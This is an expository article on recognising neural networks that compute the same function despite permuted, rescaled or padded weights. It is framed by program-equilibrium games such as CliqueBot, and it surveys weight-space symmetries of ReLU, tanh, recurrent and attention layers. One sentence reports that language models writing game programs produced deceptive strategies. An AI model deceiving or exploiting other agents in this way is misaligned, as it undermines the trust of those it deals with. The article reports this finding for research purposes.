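# Recognizing a functionally identical neural network when its weights have been permuted or rescaled

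## Background: neural networks that read each other's weights before they act

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a long list of adjustable numbers called weights. Many different lists produce the same behaviour. For example, an engineer can reorder the network's internal units, or rescale some weights and adjust others to compensate, without changing the network's output for any input. Recognizing a functionally identical network means working out from two different lists of weights that both networks give the same output for every input.

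The problem is especially important in open-source game theory, the study of games in which the players are programs that can read one another before they act. Some of these programs cooperate only with copies of themselves. What counts as a copy is clear enough for ordinary source code, but not for neural networks. An agent that uses a poor definition may refuse to cooperate with a network equivalent to itself, or cooperate with one that then exploits it.

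### The Prisoner's Dilemma as a game between programs

In the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose once whether to cooperate or defect, without seeing the other's choice. Each cell of the table gives the row player's payoff first.

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Defect** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player scores one point more by defecting, whatever the other player does: 4 instead of 3 against a cooperator, and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. So both defect and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both cooperated. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only pair of choices from which neither player gains by changing alone. The game is played only once, so there is no later round in which to punish defection.

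These numbers are the G = 3 case of a family of payoffs that Oesterheld and colleagues (2023) describe in *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* with a single parameter G greater than 1. Both players get G if they cooperate and 1 if they defect, while a lone defector gets G + 1 and a lone cooperator gets 0. Whatever the other player does, cooperating lowers a player's own score by exactly 1 point and raises the other player's by exactly G.

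In the program game, each player submits a program instead of an action. Each program receives the other program as its input and outputs "cooperate" or "defect", and the table then determines the payoffs. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) defines the outcome in two lines of Python as the first agent run on the second agent's source code, paired with the second run on the first's. A program equilibrium is a pair of programs where neither player could do better by submitting a different one.

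The most recent formal treatment, *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026), adds the condition that every admissible program must halt when given any other as input. The condition is needed because the obvious strategy is to simulate the opponent, and two programs that simulate each other never halt. The paper defines programs broadly enough to include both software code and model weights.

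### CliqueBot

In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) built on John von Neumann's observation that a computer program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read and compare. Tennenholtz's program for the Prisoner's Dilemma cooperates if the two submitted programs are the same and defects otherwise. This makes mutual cooperation an equilibrium without requiring either program to predict what the other will do.

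If both players submit this program, the comparison succeeds on both sides, both programs cooperate, and each player gets 3. If one player switches to any other program, the files differ, whatever the new program would do. The comparison inside the unchanged program then fails, and that program defects. The player who switched now gets at most 1 instead of 3, so switching leaves them worse off. By symmetry, the same holds for the other player.

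Nakayama, in *Mutual Cooperation and Unilateral Altruism in a One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma*, uses the payoffs given above and adds the self-recognizing program to the table as a third option:

| | Always cooperate | Always defect | Self-recognizing |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Always cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 | 0, 4 |
| **Always defect** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| **Self-recognizing** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 | 3, 3 |

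Mutual defection is still an equilibrium, but a weak one. Against a constant defector, a player gets 1 from either defecting or using the self-recognizing program, so switching to the program loses nothing. Two players who have both switched get 3 each when they meet. Nakayama concludes that only the self-recognizing program is stable in an evolving population.

The idea is much older than Tennenholtz's paper. Howard (1988), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, called the program MIRROR and worked out an imaginary tournament in which five MIRRORs and five constant defectors each play every other entrant once. At his payoffs (the G = 2 case), a MIRROR collects 13 points and a defector 9; at G = 3, the MIRROR would collect 17. Howard also explained how a program can contain its own text in order to recognize it, a problem Tennenholtz's language avoids by supplying both programs for comparison.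 The text of Howard's program has two parts, and the second repeats the first in quotation marks. The instructions check that the opponent has this form. Howard printed a working version in BASIC.

According to a note at the end of Howard's article, R. P. McAfee reached the same result independently in an unpublished 1984 paper. Ariel Rubinstein described the program in a 1998 book. Tennenholtz introduced the concept of program equilibrium and proved more generally that, in any game, program equilibria can achieve every feasible combination of payoffs that gives each player at least what the others cannot prevent that player from getting. The program is now usually called CliqueBot, a name from *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014).

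### The old complaint

Howard pointed out the weakness in his BASIC program. If someone inserts a few extra spaces in one line and makes the matching change in the quoted part, the new program still recognizes its own copies but defects against the original. A population could split into many such types, which follow the same strategy but defect against each other because their spacing differs.

Barasz and colleagues give the example of two CliqueBots that encode programs as numbers in different ways, and they compare an ecology of such agents to "an all-out war between incompatible cliques". Critch and colleagues report that Patrick LaVictoire and co-authors similarly thought exact equality was too fragile for practical use.

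One repair is to give the program a list of acceptable source codes, but somebody has to draw up the list in advance, which Barasz and colleagues disliked. They went on to propose agents that cooperate when they can prove that the opponent will. Another repair, suggested by Howard, is to compare only the subroutine that plays the Prisoner's Dilemma. Irrelevant differences elsewhere in the code then don't matter, but extra spaces inside the subroutine still make the comparison fail.

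No algorithm can decide in every case whether two arbitrary programs in a general-purpose language compute the same function. Nakayama notes that this follows from Rice's theorem, a basic result of computability theory, and proposes a weaker criterion that an algorithm can decide. Two programs are kin if both descend from a common ancestor by a known kind of harmless rewriting, such as adding redundant instructions. A program that cooperates with its kin reaches many more partners than CliqueBot does and still excludes unrelated ones.

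Nakayama's compromise carries over fairly well to neural networks. A feed-forward network, in which numbers pass once from input to output, is far more limited than a general program. It has no loops and always halts, so Rice's theorem does not rule out a complete test for such networks. Some of the rewritings that leave a network's behavior unchanged are also easy to describe.

### Weight vectors and realized functions

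A neuron in a neural network multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds the products together with another number (the bias), and applies a fixed simple function to the total. A common function keeps positive totals and replaces negative ones with zero. Neurons form layers, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. The layers between input and output are called hidden layers.

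An example network has one input x, two hidden neurons and one output. The first hidden neuron computes max(0, 2x + 1) and the second computes max(0, −x + 3). The output is the first result minus the second, plus 0.5. At x = 1 the hidden neurons give 3 and 2, so the output is 1.5.

Someone who wants to store this network needs only seven numbers and an agreed order in which to write them. With each hidden neuron's weight and bias first, then the two output weights, then the output bias, the list is

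(2, 1, −1, 3, 1, −1, 0.5).

This list is the network's weight vector: all its weights and biases in one row. The realized function is the input-output map that the network computes, here the rule that takes x to the output. Now write the two hidden neurons in the opposite order and move their output weights along with them:

(−1, 3, 2, 1, −1, 1, 0.5).

The swap changes six of the seven entries but not the realized function, because the output is a sum, which does not depend on the order of its terms. Swaps like this one and certain rescalings are symmetries, which are weight changes that preserve the realized function.

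An agent that cooperates only with copies of itself needs a copy test, a rule for deciding whether the opponent counts as a copy. CliqueBot's rule, applied to networks, compares two weight vectors entry by entry, so it would reject the swapped network above. This is called syntactic conditioning because the agent acts on how the opponent's program is written, which here means its raw weights. Under functional conditioning, the agent acts only on the function that the opponent's program computes. If w and w′ are two weight vectors with the same realized function, an agent that conditions functionally must take the same action whether it reads w or w′, while an agent that conditions syntactically may treat them differently.

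Two networks that compute the same function can act differently when they play each other, because each takes the other's weights as input. Let A be a network that cooperates exactly when it reads A's own weight vector, and let B be A with two neurons swapped. B computes the same function as A, so it also cooperates exactly when it reads A's weights. When the two meet, B reads A's weights and cooperates, but A reads B's weights and defects, so A gets 4 and B gets 0.

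Nakayama proved that this holds generally for programs. For every program that cooperates only with members of its own family, there is a program outside the family that computes the same function. Every member of the family defects against this second program, even though it cooperates with all of them.

A designer can avoid such a lopsided result by keeping the comparison outside the network, in a short program that checks the weights it carries against the weights it reads. Both programs then detect a mismatch and defect, so each gets 1 point, 2 fewer than two equivalent networks could each have got by cooperating.

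### Learning agents in transparent games

Most of the programs in this literature are hand-written and a few lines long. As of 2023, Oesterheld and colleagues knew of only one published machine-learning work on program equilibrium, Hutter's *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents* (2021).

Hutter's agents do not read weights. Each can predict how the opponent will act against it, and its whole policy for the Prisoner's Dilemma consists of four probabilities:

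- of reacting to the prediction at all, as opposed to acting independently of it;
- of cooperating when it acts independently;
- of cooperating after it predicts cooperation;
- of cooperating after it predicts defection.

Hutter caps the first probability at 0.999 so that two agents predicting each other must eventually stop. The payoffs are ten times those in the first table, and the agents adjust their probabilities after every round.

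Agents that follow the gradient of their own payoff end up defecting against each other. Hutter started some of these agents close to a policy from *Robust program equilibrium* (2018) that mirrors the predicted action. These agents cooperated at first, but their cooperation began to decay after a few hundred steps. Against an opponent that nearly always mirrors, the small change that most increases an agent's payoff is a shift toward unconditional cooperation, but an unconditional cooperator gives the opponent no reason to keep cooperating.

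LOLA and SOS, two learning rules that account for the opponent's next update, did much better. In pairs of LOLA learners, the better-off agent averaged about 29.2 points and the other about 28.7, out of the 30 that full cooperation yields.

These agents respond to their opponent's predicted behaviour, so rewriting the opponent without changing its behaviour could not mislead them. But Hutter assumes the prediction is available, using a policy space so small that a formula gives both players' action probabilities exactly. The experiments do not show how an agent would extract such a prediction from a real network's weights.

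In *Parametric Open Source Games* (Todorov, ten Napel and Müller, 2026), each player's behaviour depends directly on the opponent's parameters. Each player i picks one number θᵢ between −5 and 5 and cooperates with probability σ(θᵢ + γθⱼ), where θⱼ is the opponent's number and σ is the sigmoid, an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability. The coupling γ sets how strongly a player's behaviour responds to the opponent's number. When γ = 0, the opponent's number has no effect.

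Selfish learning changes direction at a definite value of γ, and the property of the payoffs noted earlier makes the calculation short. Start at θ₁ = θ₂ = 0, where both cooperate with probability ½ and the sigmoid has slope ¼. If player 1 raises θ₁ by a small amount δ, then

- player 1's own probability of cooperating rises by δ/4, which costs δ/4 points;
- player 2's probability rises by γδ/4, which brings player 1 a gain of 3γδ/4.

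The sum is (3γ − 1)δ/4, which is positive exactly when γ exceeds 1/3. For a general symmetric game Todorov and colleagues derive the threshold

γ* = (T + P − R − S) / (R + T − P − S),

with R for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection, T for the lone defector and S for the lone cooperator. Inserting the one-parameter family gives 1/G. Their own Prisoner's Dilemma has T = 5, hence a threshold of 3/7, and in simulations across four games learning switched direction very near the predicted values.

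The threshold determines which way learning moves from the midpoint, but not whether the players reach an equilibrium. At γ = 0.7, well above 3/7, Todorov and colleagues found that a player facing a fully cooperative opponent could still gain about a point by deviating. Deviating also raises a player's payoff when T = 4. Against an opponent at θ = 5, a player who also chooses 5 gets almost exactly 3, while one who drops to −4 gets about 3.3. With Todorov and colleagues' payoffs and γ = 1.5, the cooperative corner is an equilibrium.

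They also tried a version in which a small neural network helps turn the two parameters into a probability, and the players learn both this network and the coupling. Cooperation emerged reliably when the coupling started above the threshold, but not when it started at zero.

This is literally conditioning on parameters, but the copy problem cannot arise. For a given γ, different values of θ always yield different responses to the opponent, so only one θ produces each function, and the syntactic and functional readings coincide. Even in the neural version, a player's action depends on the opponent's θ and never on the weights of the opponent's network.

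In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) had language models write and submit programs, and observed both cooperative and deceptive strategies. Those programs were readable code, so the setting differs from one in which a neural network takes all of another network's weights as input.

### The size obstacle

Part of the reason is the size of the input. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that under full transparency, at least one of the two models must take as input a model with at least as many parameters as itself, whereas most successes of machine learning use models orders of magnitude larger than their inputs.

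The simplest kind of network, in which each first-layer neuron has its own weight for every input number, cannot read an opponent of its own size. If it reads N numbers, its first neuron alone has N weights, and the biases and output weights bring the total above N. For example, a network with a single hidden neuron would need ten numbers (seven input weights, a bias, an output weight and an output bias) to read the seven-number network above. An opponent of its own size would also have ten numbers, but it could read only seven.

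The obstacle applies to networks that must learn what to do with an opponent's weights. A hand-written copy test can compare two lists of any length entry by entry. A learned reader needs a more compact method, such as applying the same few weights to many parts of the input, processing the opponent's weights in pieces, or working from a summary. Oesterheld and colleagues reduced the summary to a single number that measures how similar the two policies are.

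The reader can also be much larger than the network it reads. *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games* (2026) builds on work in which a large language model read and wrote the parameters of small networks as numbers, and identified what a trained network had been trained on. Two players of equal size don't have this advantage when they read each other.

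## Listing the weight changes that leave a network's function unchanged

A test for copied networks can ignore a difference between two weight vectors only if its designer knows that the difference leaves the network's function unchanged. Which differences do so depends on the architecture, which includes the number and width of the layers, each neuron's activation function, and how the parts connect. The same rescaling can preserve the function of one kind of network and change that of another.

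### Networks A and B

Two small networks serve as the example from here on. Each has one input x, two hidden neurons and no output bias. Their neurons use the function max(0, t) from the earlier example, which is called ReLU (short for rectified linear unit) and written relu(t). Network A computes

2·relu(3x + 4) + 5·relu(−x).

Its weight vector gives the input weight, bias and output weight of one neuron and then those of the other:

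(3, 4, 2, −1, 0, 5).

Network B has the weight vector

(−0.5, 0, 10, 6, 8, 1),

which stands for 10·relu(−0.5x) + 1·relu(6x + 8). The two vectors disagree in all six places. But relu(−0.5x) is half of relu(−x), and relu(6x + 8) is twice relu(3x + 4), so B's formula reduces to 5·relu(−x) + 2·relu(3x + 4). That is A's formula with the terms in the other order. Both networks output 14 at x = 1, 7 at x = −1 and 10 at x = −2.

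B is A with its two neurons rescaled and then swapped. A's first neuron has its weight and bias doubled and its output weight halved, and A's second neuron has its weight and bias halved and its output weight doubled.

### Reordering, rescaling and flipping signs

Given an input x, a network with one hidden layer computes W₂σ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂. Here W₁ and W₂ are the weight matrices, b₁ and b₂ are the bias vectors, and σ is the activation function, a fixed function that each hidden neuron applies to the weighted sum of its inputs plus its bias.

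Let P be a permutation matrix, which puts the entries of a list in a new order. Reordering the hidden neurons means the replacement

W₁ → PW₁, b₁ → Pb₁, W₂ → W₂Pᵀ,

where Pᵀ undoes P. Deng, Shen and Xiong (2026), in *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries*, give the proof in a line: σ treats all neurons alike, so σ(Pz) = Pσ(z), and then PᵀP cancels. The argument works for any activation function, provided that all neurons in the layer share it.

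Rescaling uses a diagonal matrix D, which multiplies each neuron's total by its own positive number:

W₁ → DW₁, b₁ → Db₁, W₂ → W₂D⁻¹.

For ReLU, relu(cz) = c·relu(z) whenever c is positive, so D passes through the activation function and D⁻¹ then cancels it. The same identity holds for Leaky ReLU, a variant that shrinks negative totals instead of setting them to zero. The identity fails for tanh and the sigmoid, the two common S-shaped activation functions. It also fails for ReLU when c is negative. For example, if c = −1 and z = 1, relu(cz) is 0 but c·relu(z) is −1.

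Tanh has a different symmetry. Because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), a tanh neuron with its weight, bias and output weight all negated contributes exactly what it did before. In matrix form, with S a diagonal matrix of 1s and −1s,

W₁ → SW₁, b₁ → Sb₁, W₂ → W₂S,

and the two copies of S cancel. The sigmoid satisfies σ(−z) = 1 − σ(z) instead. A sigmoid neuron with output weight a can therefore flip its signs too, but only if the output bias rises by a to compensate.

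In a deep network every hidden layer has its own P and D, and each weight matrix meets two of them:

Wₗ → (PₗDₗ) Wₗ (Pₗ₋₁Dₗ₋₁)⁻¹, bₗ → PₗDₗbₗ.

The values leaving layer l are then PₗDₗ times their old values, and the next layer's weight matrix undoes the change. The network's inputs and outputs keep their order and scale because users rely on both.

Shortcut connections restrict which weight changes preserve a network's function. A residual network adds each block's input to its output element by element, so the two must stay aligned. Deng and colleagues point out that both sides of the block must therefore share the same P and D, and only the neurons inside the block can be permuted or rescaled independently. Reordering the two sides separately, as the plain formula allows, usually changes the function.

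Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, collect the symmetries of many other components. Three of them turn up in ordinary networks:

| Component | Harmless change | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Two layers with no activation function between them | W₁ → gW₁, b₁ → gb₁, W₂ → W₂g⁻¹ for any invertible matrix g | g⁻¹g cancels |
| Batch normalization, which subtracts a neuron's average over a batch of inputs and divides by its spread | Multiply the neuron's incoming weights by any positive number | The average and the spread grow by the same factor |
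| Softmax, which turns a list of scores into probabilities | Add one vector to every row of the last weight matrix | All scores shift equally, so their exponentials keep the same ratios |

Batch normalization needs no compensating change further on. In practice the symmetry is only approximate, because implementations add a small constant before dividing.

### Recurrent networks

A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time and keeps a list of numbers h, the hidden state, which it updates at every step:

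hₜ = σ(Whₜ₋₁ + Uxₜ + b), with output Vhₜ.

The matrix W both reads the hidden state and writes it. Reordering the hidden neurons therefore changes W on both sides:

W → PWPᵀ, U → PU, b → Pb, V → VPᵀ.

The proof is by induction over time steps. If the original network's state at time t − 1 is h and the reordered network's state is Ph, then the reordered network computes σ(PWPᵀPh + PUxₜ + Pb), which equals P times the original network's update. The starting state must also be reordered, unless it is all zeros.

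With two hidden neurons, W has rows (a, b) and (c, d). Swapping the neurons reorders both the rows and the columns, giving (d, c) and (b, a). Swapping only the rows gives (c, d) and (a, b), which generally defines a different network. Rescaling and sign flips also act on both sides of W, with PD or PS replacing P and its inverse replacing Pᵀ.

Kozyra and Bronstein (2026) state the general rule in *Interfaces and Modules*. When the coordinates are permuted, a weight matrix W that maps one set of coordinates I to another set J becomes P_J W P_Iᵀ, and parts of the network that share a set of coordinates must use the same permutation for it. The recurrent formula is the case where I and J are the same.

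### Attention

Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, are built around attention. The network multiplies the input vector at each position in a text by the matrices W_Q, W_K and W_V to get a query, a key and a value. It scores a pair of positions by the inner product of one position's query with the other's key, turns the scores into proportions with a softmax, and averages the values in those proportions.

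The scores depend on W_Q and W_K only through the product W_Q W_Kᵀ. For any invertible matrix g, the replacement

W_Q → W_Q g⁻¹, W_K → W_K gᵀ

leaves that product as it was, because g⁻¹g cancels in the middle. This is a change of basis for the queries and keys. The values have a basis of their own, which the output matrix W_O can undo in the same way: W_V → W_V g⁻¹, W_O → gW_O.

Most transformers run several such computations, called heads, in parallel. The layer's output is a sum of one term per head, so reordering the heads doesn't change it as long as each head keeps its own query, key, value and output matrices. Kozyra and Bronstein mention another symmetry in models that add a bias to the keys. Adding any fixed vector to that bias shifts all the scores of a given query by the same amount, which leaves the softmax output unchanged.

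A basis change has many more free parameters than a rescaling. If queries and keys have 64 coordinates, g has 64 × 64 = 4,096 adjustable entries per head, whereas 64 ReLU neurons have only 64 scale factors. Many language models rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on the position in the text. In those models, g must commute with the rotations, which rules out most choices of g.

Lists drawn up by hand can include changes that alter the function and omit changes that preserve it. Kozyra and Bronstein found that an earlier encoding of attention by Kofinas and colleagues (2024) allowed coordinates to mix across heads, which changes the function, and left out valid reorderings of the values. A copy test based on that encoding could accept a different network or reject an equivalent one. Kozyra and Bronstein instead use a program to derive the permitted reorderings from a network's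 code. They prove that every reordering it outputs preserves the function, but it does not search for continuous symmetries such as the basis changes.

### Dead, duplicated, split and padded neurons

Some changes alter the number of neurons, and therefore the length of the weight vector. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (Theiss, Saxe and colleagues, 2026) lists these changes for networks with one hidden layer.

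The simplest change is to pad the network with a neuron whose output weight is zero. Such a neuron contributes nothing, whatever its input weight and bias. Padding network A this way gives, for example, (3, 4, 2, −1, 0, 5, 7, −2, 0), where the 7 and the −2 could be any numbers. Several added neurons can also cancel one another, such as two with the same input weight and bias but output weights of 6 and −6.

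Splitting replaces one neuron with copies whose output weights add up to the original's. Since 2·relu(3x + 4) equals 0.5·relu(3x + 4) + 1.5·relu(3x + 4), network A can also be written as the nine numbers (3, 4, 0.5, 3, 4, 1.5, −1, 0, 5). Any two output weights that add up to 2 would work, including 100 and −98. Merging reverses this by replacing neurons that have identical input weights and biases with one neuron whose output weight is the sum of theirs.

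A dead neuron outputs zero for every input. This happens easily in the second or a later layer of a ReLU network, because neurons there receive only inputs that are zero or positive. If a neuron's incoming weights and bias are all negative, the weighted sum of its inputs plus the bias is never positive, so ReLU sets its output to zero. Its outgoing weights can then take any values without changing the network's function, and its incoming weights can change too as long as they stay negative.

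ReLU also satisfies relu(z) − relu(−z) = z for every z, so the difference between two neurons with opposite inputs is linear. Equivalently, relu(z) = z + relu(−z), so a neuron's incoming weights and bias can be negated without changing the network's function if the rest of the network supplies the missing linear term z.

Because of these changes, Theiss and colleagues define orbits that include networks of different widths. Two weight vectors belong to the same orbit if a finite chain of the listed changes turns one into the other, even if the chain passes through larger networks.

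The changes above preserve the output for every possible input. If only certain inputs will occur, other changes can preserve it too. For example, if a network's second input is always twice its first, adding 2c to a neuron's weight on the first input and subtracting c from its weight on the second leaves the output unchanged for any c. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) calls this input-nullspace invariance. It is not a symmetry in the sense used here, because the original and changed networks can give different outputs when the second input isn't twice the first.

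### How many weight vectors share an orbit

A hidden layer of 32 neurons has 32! orderings, about 2.6 × 10³⁵. Two such layers have (32!)², about 7 × 10⁷⁰, because any ordering of one can be combined with any ordering of the other. With tanh, each neuron also has two sign choices, which brings a single layer of 32 to about 10⁴⁵ weight vectors. The count is lower only if some neurons are identical, since swapping those leaves the weight vector unchanged.

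Attention allows more reorderings that leave the function unchanged. According to Kozyra and Bronstein, each head's query and key coordinates can be reordered together, its value coordinates can be reordered independently, and whole heads can be swapped. In GPT-2 Small, an early language model with 12 heads of 64 coordinates in each block, this gives (64!)²⁴ × 12!, or roughly 10²¹⁴⁷, arrangements of one attention layer.

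With ReLU, each hidden neuron in these arrangements can also be rescaled by any positive factor. The first neuron of network A can have weights (3c, 4c, 2/c) for any c > 0, and the second can be rescaled independently. A's orbit therefore consists of two separate two-dimensional surfaces in the six-dimensional space of weight vectors, one for each order of the neurons.

Subtracting the two scale factors from the six weights leaves four numbers that affect the function: the positions of the two kinks in its graph, x = −4/3 and x = 0, and the changes of slope there, 6 and 5. Deng and colleagues prove a general version of this count. They measure the complexity of a class of ReLU networks by the number of functions needed to approximate the whole class to a given accuracy. They show that this complexity grows as if the class had S − H adjustable numbers instead of S, where S is the number of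 weights and biases and H is the number of neurons that can be rescaled.

The saving matters less as layers get wider. For a network with one input and one hidden layer, nearly a third of the parameters are redundant in this way. In a deep network whose layers all have width W, the share is only about 1/(W + 1).

### Whether the list is complete

If the listed symmetries can turn one weight vector into another, the two networks compute the same function. The converse holds only if the list is complete, which requires a proof. Without that proof, a copy test that handles every listed symmetry may still miss a functionally identical network.

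The earliest such proofs are for S-shaped activation functions. Zhao and colleagues trace the permutation symmetry to Hecht-Nielsen (1990) and the sign flips of tanh to Chen and colleagues (1993). Hecht-Nielsen also showed that, for one hidden layer of h neurons, every weight vector has a reordered copy inside a cone that fills only 1/h of the weight space. This was an early step toward a standard form.

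Sussmann (1992) proved that reordering neurons and flipping their signs are the only weight changes that preserve the function of a tanh network with one hidden layer and no redundant neurons. Two such networks that compute the same function must also have the same number of neurons. A network has no redundant neurons if no output weight is zero, no neuron is constant, and no two neurons compute the same value up to sign. A network that fails one of these conditions can lose a neuron without any change to its function, so the theorem applies once the network has been pruned.

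*Complete Identification of Deep ReLU Networks through Łukasiewicz Logic* (2026) reports that all the redundancy in tanh networks of any architecture comes from the identity tanh(t) = −tanh(−t). Zhao and colleagues list a similar result by Kimura (2002) for recurrent tanh networks. According to *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (Grillo and Montúfar, 2026), researchers have only recently begun to classify the symmetries of transformers.

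One way to list these changes for ReLU networks is to look for rules that apply to the whole weight space, turning every weight vector into another with the same function. Deng and colleagues prove that permutation and positive rescaling are the only such rules if every hidden layer has at least two neurons, the inputs include every point in some ball, however small, and the rule is quasianalytic. Quasianalyticity is a strong form of smoothness under which a map's behaviour near one point determines it everywhere. The permutation must be the same for every weight vector, though the scale factors can vary.

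A copy test compares two particular networks, so it requires a stronger property. Permuting and rescaling a given weight vector must be able to produce every other weight vector that realizes the same function. Mathematicians call a weight vector with this property identifiable. Many ReLU networks lack it, and the additional weight changes that preserve their function are known as hidden symmetries.

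### One function, two orbits

The smallest examples need only one hidden layer. Consider the tent-shaped function that is zero outside the interval from −1 to 1 and rises to a peak of 1 at x = 0. Two different networks compute it:

relu(x + 1) − 2·relu(x) + relu(x − 1)

relu(−x − 1) − 2·relu(−x) + relu(−x + 1).

The first network has only positive input weights and the second has only negative ones. Neither reordering neurons nor multiplying weights by a positive number changes a weight's sign, so the networks lie in different orbits. Neither network could compute the function with fewer neurons, because the function has three kinks and each neuron produces at most one.

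The formula relu(z) = z + relu(−z) explains the coincidence. Negating the input to all three ReLUs creates the linear terms (x + 1) − 2x + (x − 1), which sum to zero. Negating inputs cannot produce an equivalent network of the same size for Network A, because its linear terms are 6x + 8 and −5x, and neither these terms nor their sum is zero.

Theiss and colleagues turned this observation into an exact criterion for one hidden layer. They split each neuron's contribution into a bent part and a straight part, using relu(z) = |z|/2 + z/2. For a neuron with one input, bias b, input weight w and output weight a, two quantities then matter:

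- the total of a·√(w² + b²) over all neurons that bend at the same place;
- the straight part, which is half the sum of a·(wx + b) over all neurons.

Network A has the totals 2 × 5 = 10 for the kink at −4/3 and 5 × 1 = 5 for the kink at 0, and its straight part is 0.5x + 4. Network B has the totals 1 × 10 = 10 and 10 × 0.5 = 5, and the same straight part. The criterion extends to any number of inputs. Neurons with no input weight add their constant output to the straight part.

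Theiss and colleagues prove that the changes in their catalogue can turn one network into another, possibly of a different width, exactly when the two networks agree on these quantities. Bends at different places cannot cancel each other, so networks with the same function must agree on all these quantities. The full catalogue, including changes of width, therefore connects any two networks with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons that compute the same function, although permutation and rescaling alone do not.

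Exceptions like the tent are rare. *A Complete Symmetry Classification of Shallow ReLU Networks* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) gives the full classification. *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* (Gegenfurtner, Grillo and Montúfar, 2026) summarizes the result: one-hidden-layer networks with generic weights have no hidden symmetries, and the exceptions are degenerate cases in which some of the neurons combine into a linear function. Weights are generic if they fall outside a thin set of exact coincidences, which randomly chosen weights avoid with probability 1. Zhao and colleagues cite Petzka and colleagues (2020) for a weaker condition, that permutation and rescaling suffice unless two neurons bend at the same place. The tent is a counterexample, since its neurons bend at −1, 0 and 1.

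### Hidden symmetries in deeper networks

With two or more hidden layers, hidden symmetries stop being coincidences. In *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (2019), Rolnick and Kording showed that they occur in a set of networks with positive volume, so randomly chosen weights have a real chance of landing there. Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick (2023), in *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks*, describe four causes:

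- A neuron is dead, and remains dead when its weights change a little.
- Two neurons in consecutive layers are never active together. In relu(relu(−x) − 10·relu(x)), the 10 has no effect. It could be 11 or 1,000, since the outer neuron is off whenever relu(x) is positive.
- A later neuron flattens out detail that earlier layers produced, and with it the influence of the weights behind that detail.
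- The values that reach a layer all lie in a flat subspace, so the weights of the next neuron can tilt around that subspace without any effect.

Other theorems show that networks without hidden symmetries exist, and later results apply more broadly than earlier ones. Phuong and Lampert (2020) considered architectures with at least two inputs, at least two neurons in each hidden layer, and layers that never get wider from input to output. They proved that every such architecture has an open region of weight space (one that contains all sufficiently small changes to any weights in it) where the function determines the weights up to permutation and rescaling. Grillo and Montúfar point out that this result compares these weights only with other generic weight vectors, so a non-generic vector from another orbit might still compute the same function.

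Grigsby and colleagues studied architectures in which no hidden layer is narrower than the input, and again found a positive-volume set of weight vectors without hidden symmetries. Neither result covers a network that widens and then narrows below its input width. Grillo and Montúfar closed this gap in May 2026 by showing that every architecture with at least two inputs and at least two neurons per hidden layer has an open region of weight vectors that are identifiable among all weight vectors of that architecture.

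Rolnick and Kording had earlier given geometric conditions under which an algorithm can recover a network's weights from its function. Grillo and Montúfar also note that the recovered weights are unique only among networks that meet the same conditions, and that the orientation of neurons in the last hidden layer can remain ambiguous, as it does for the tent.

An open region can be small, so these theorems don't establish how often a network is identifiable. Grigsby and colleagues estimated this frequency for random initial weights, using architectures whose input and hidden layers all had the same width. For each architecture, they drew 5,000 weight vectors and measured the functional dimension, which is the number of independent ways small weight changes can alter the function. If this dimension is below the maximum that permutation and rescaling allow, the network must have a continuous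 hidden symmetry.

| Width | Full dimension at depth 4 | Full dimension at depth 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25% | 1% |
| 10 | 48% | 3% |
| 15 | 66% | 5% |

Full dimension becomes much rarer as networks get deeper and more common as they get wider, at least when the input grows with the other layers. With the input fixed at five numbers, wider hidden layers made full dimension slightly rarer. The method samples finitely many inputs, so it can underestimate the dimension. It also misses discrete hidden symmetries like the tent's, because they do not lower the dimension. The networks were untrained, so the percentages may not carry over to trained agents.

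### Exact conditions for two hidden layers

Gegenfurtner and colleagues obtained the first exact answer for a class of deeper networks. Their networks have three layers of weights, and hence two hidden layers. The first hidden layer has at least two neurons and no more neurons than there are inputs. For generic weights, such a network has hidden symmetries exactly when the weights and biases of the second hidden layer show at least one of three sign patterns:

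1. Some neuron has only negative weights and a negative bias.
2. Some neuron has only positive weights and a positive bias.
3. There is one first-layer neuron to which every second-layer neuron gives a positive weight, while all other weights and all biases in the second layer are negative.

A ReLU neuron is dead if its pre-activation is negative on every input. If the pre-activation is always positive, the neuron acts as a linear function. Raising that neuron's bias by a small t then leaves the network's function unchanged, provided the output bias falls by t times the neuron's output weight.

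The third pattern is new and less obvious. Take the network with inputs x and y that computes

relu(relu(x) − relu(y) − 1).

The outer neuron can be active only when x exceeds 1. The kink of relu(x) at x = 0 therefore never shows in the output, and the network can move it. For example,

relu(relu(x + 5) − relu(y) − 6)

is the same function. At x = 3 and y = 1 both give 1. In general, raising the hidden neuron's bias by t and lowering each second-layer bias by t times the corresponding weight has no effect, as long as t stays above a limit that Gegenfurtner and colleagues calculate. Here that limit is −1.

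When the second hidden layer has a single neuron, as in this example, there are also discrete alternatives. The network

relu(relu(x − y) − relu(−y) − 1)

again computes the same function, although one of its first-layer neurons now reads a different combination of the inputs. No reordering or rescaling would lead an engineer from the original to this version.

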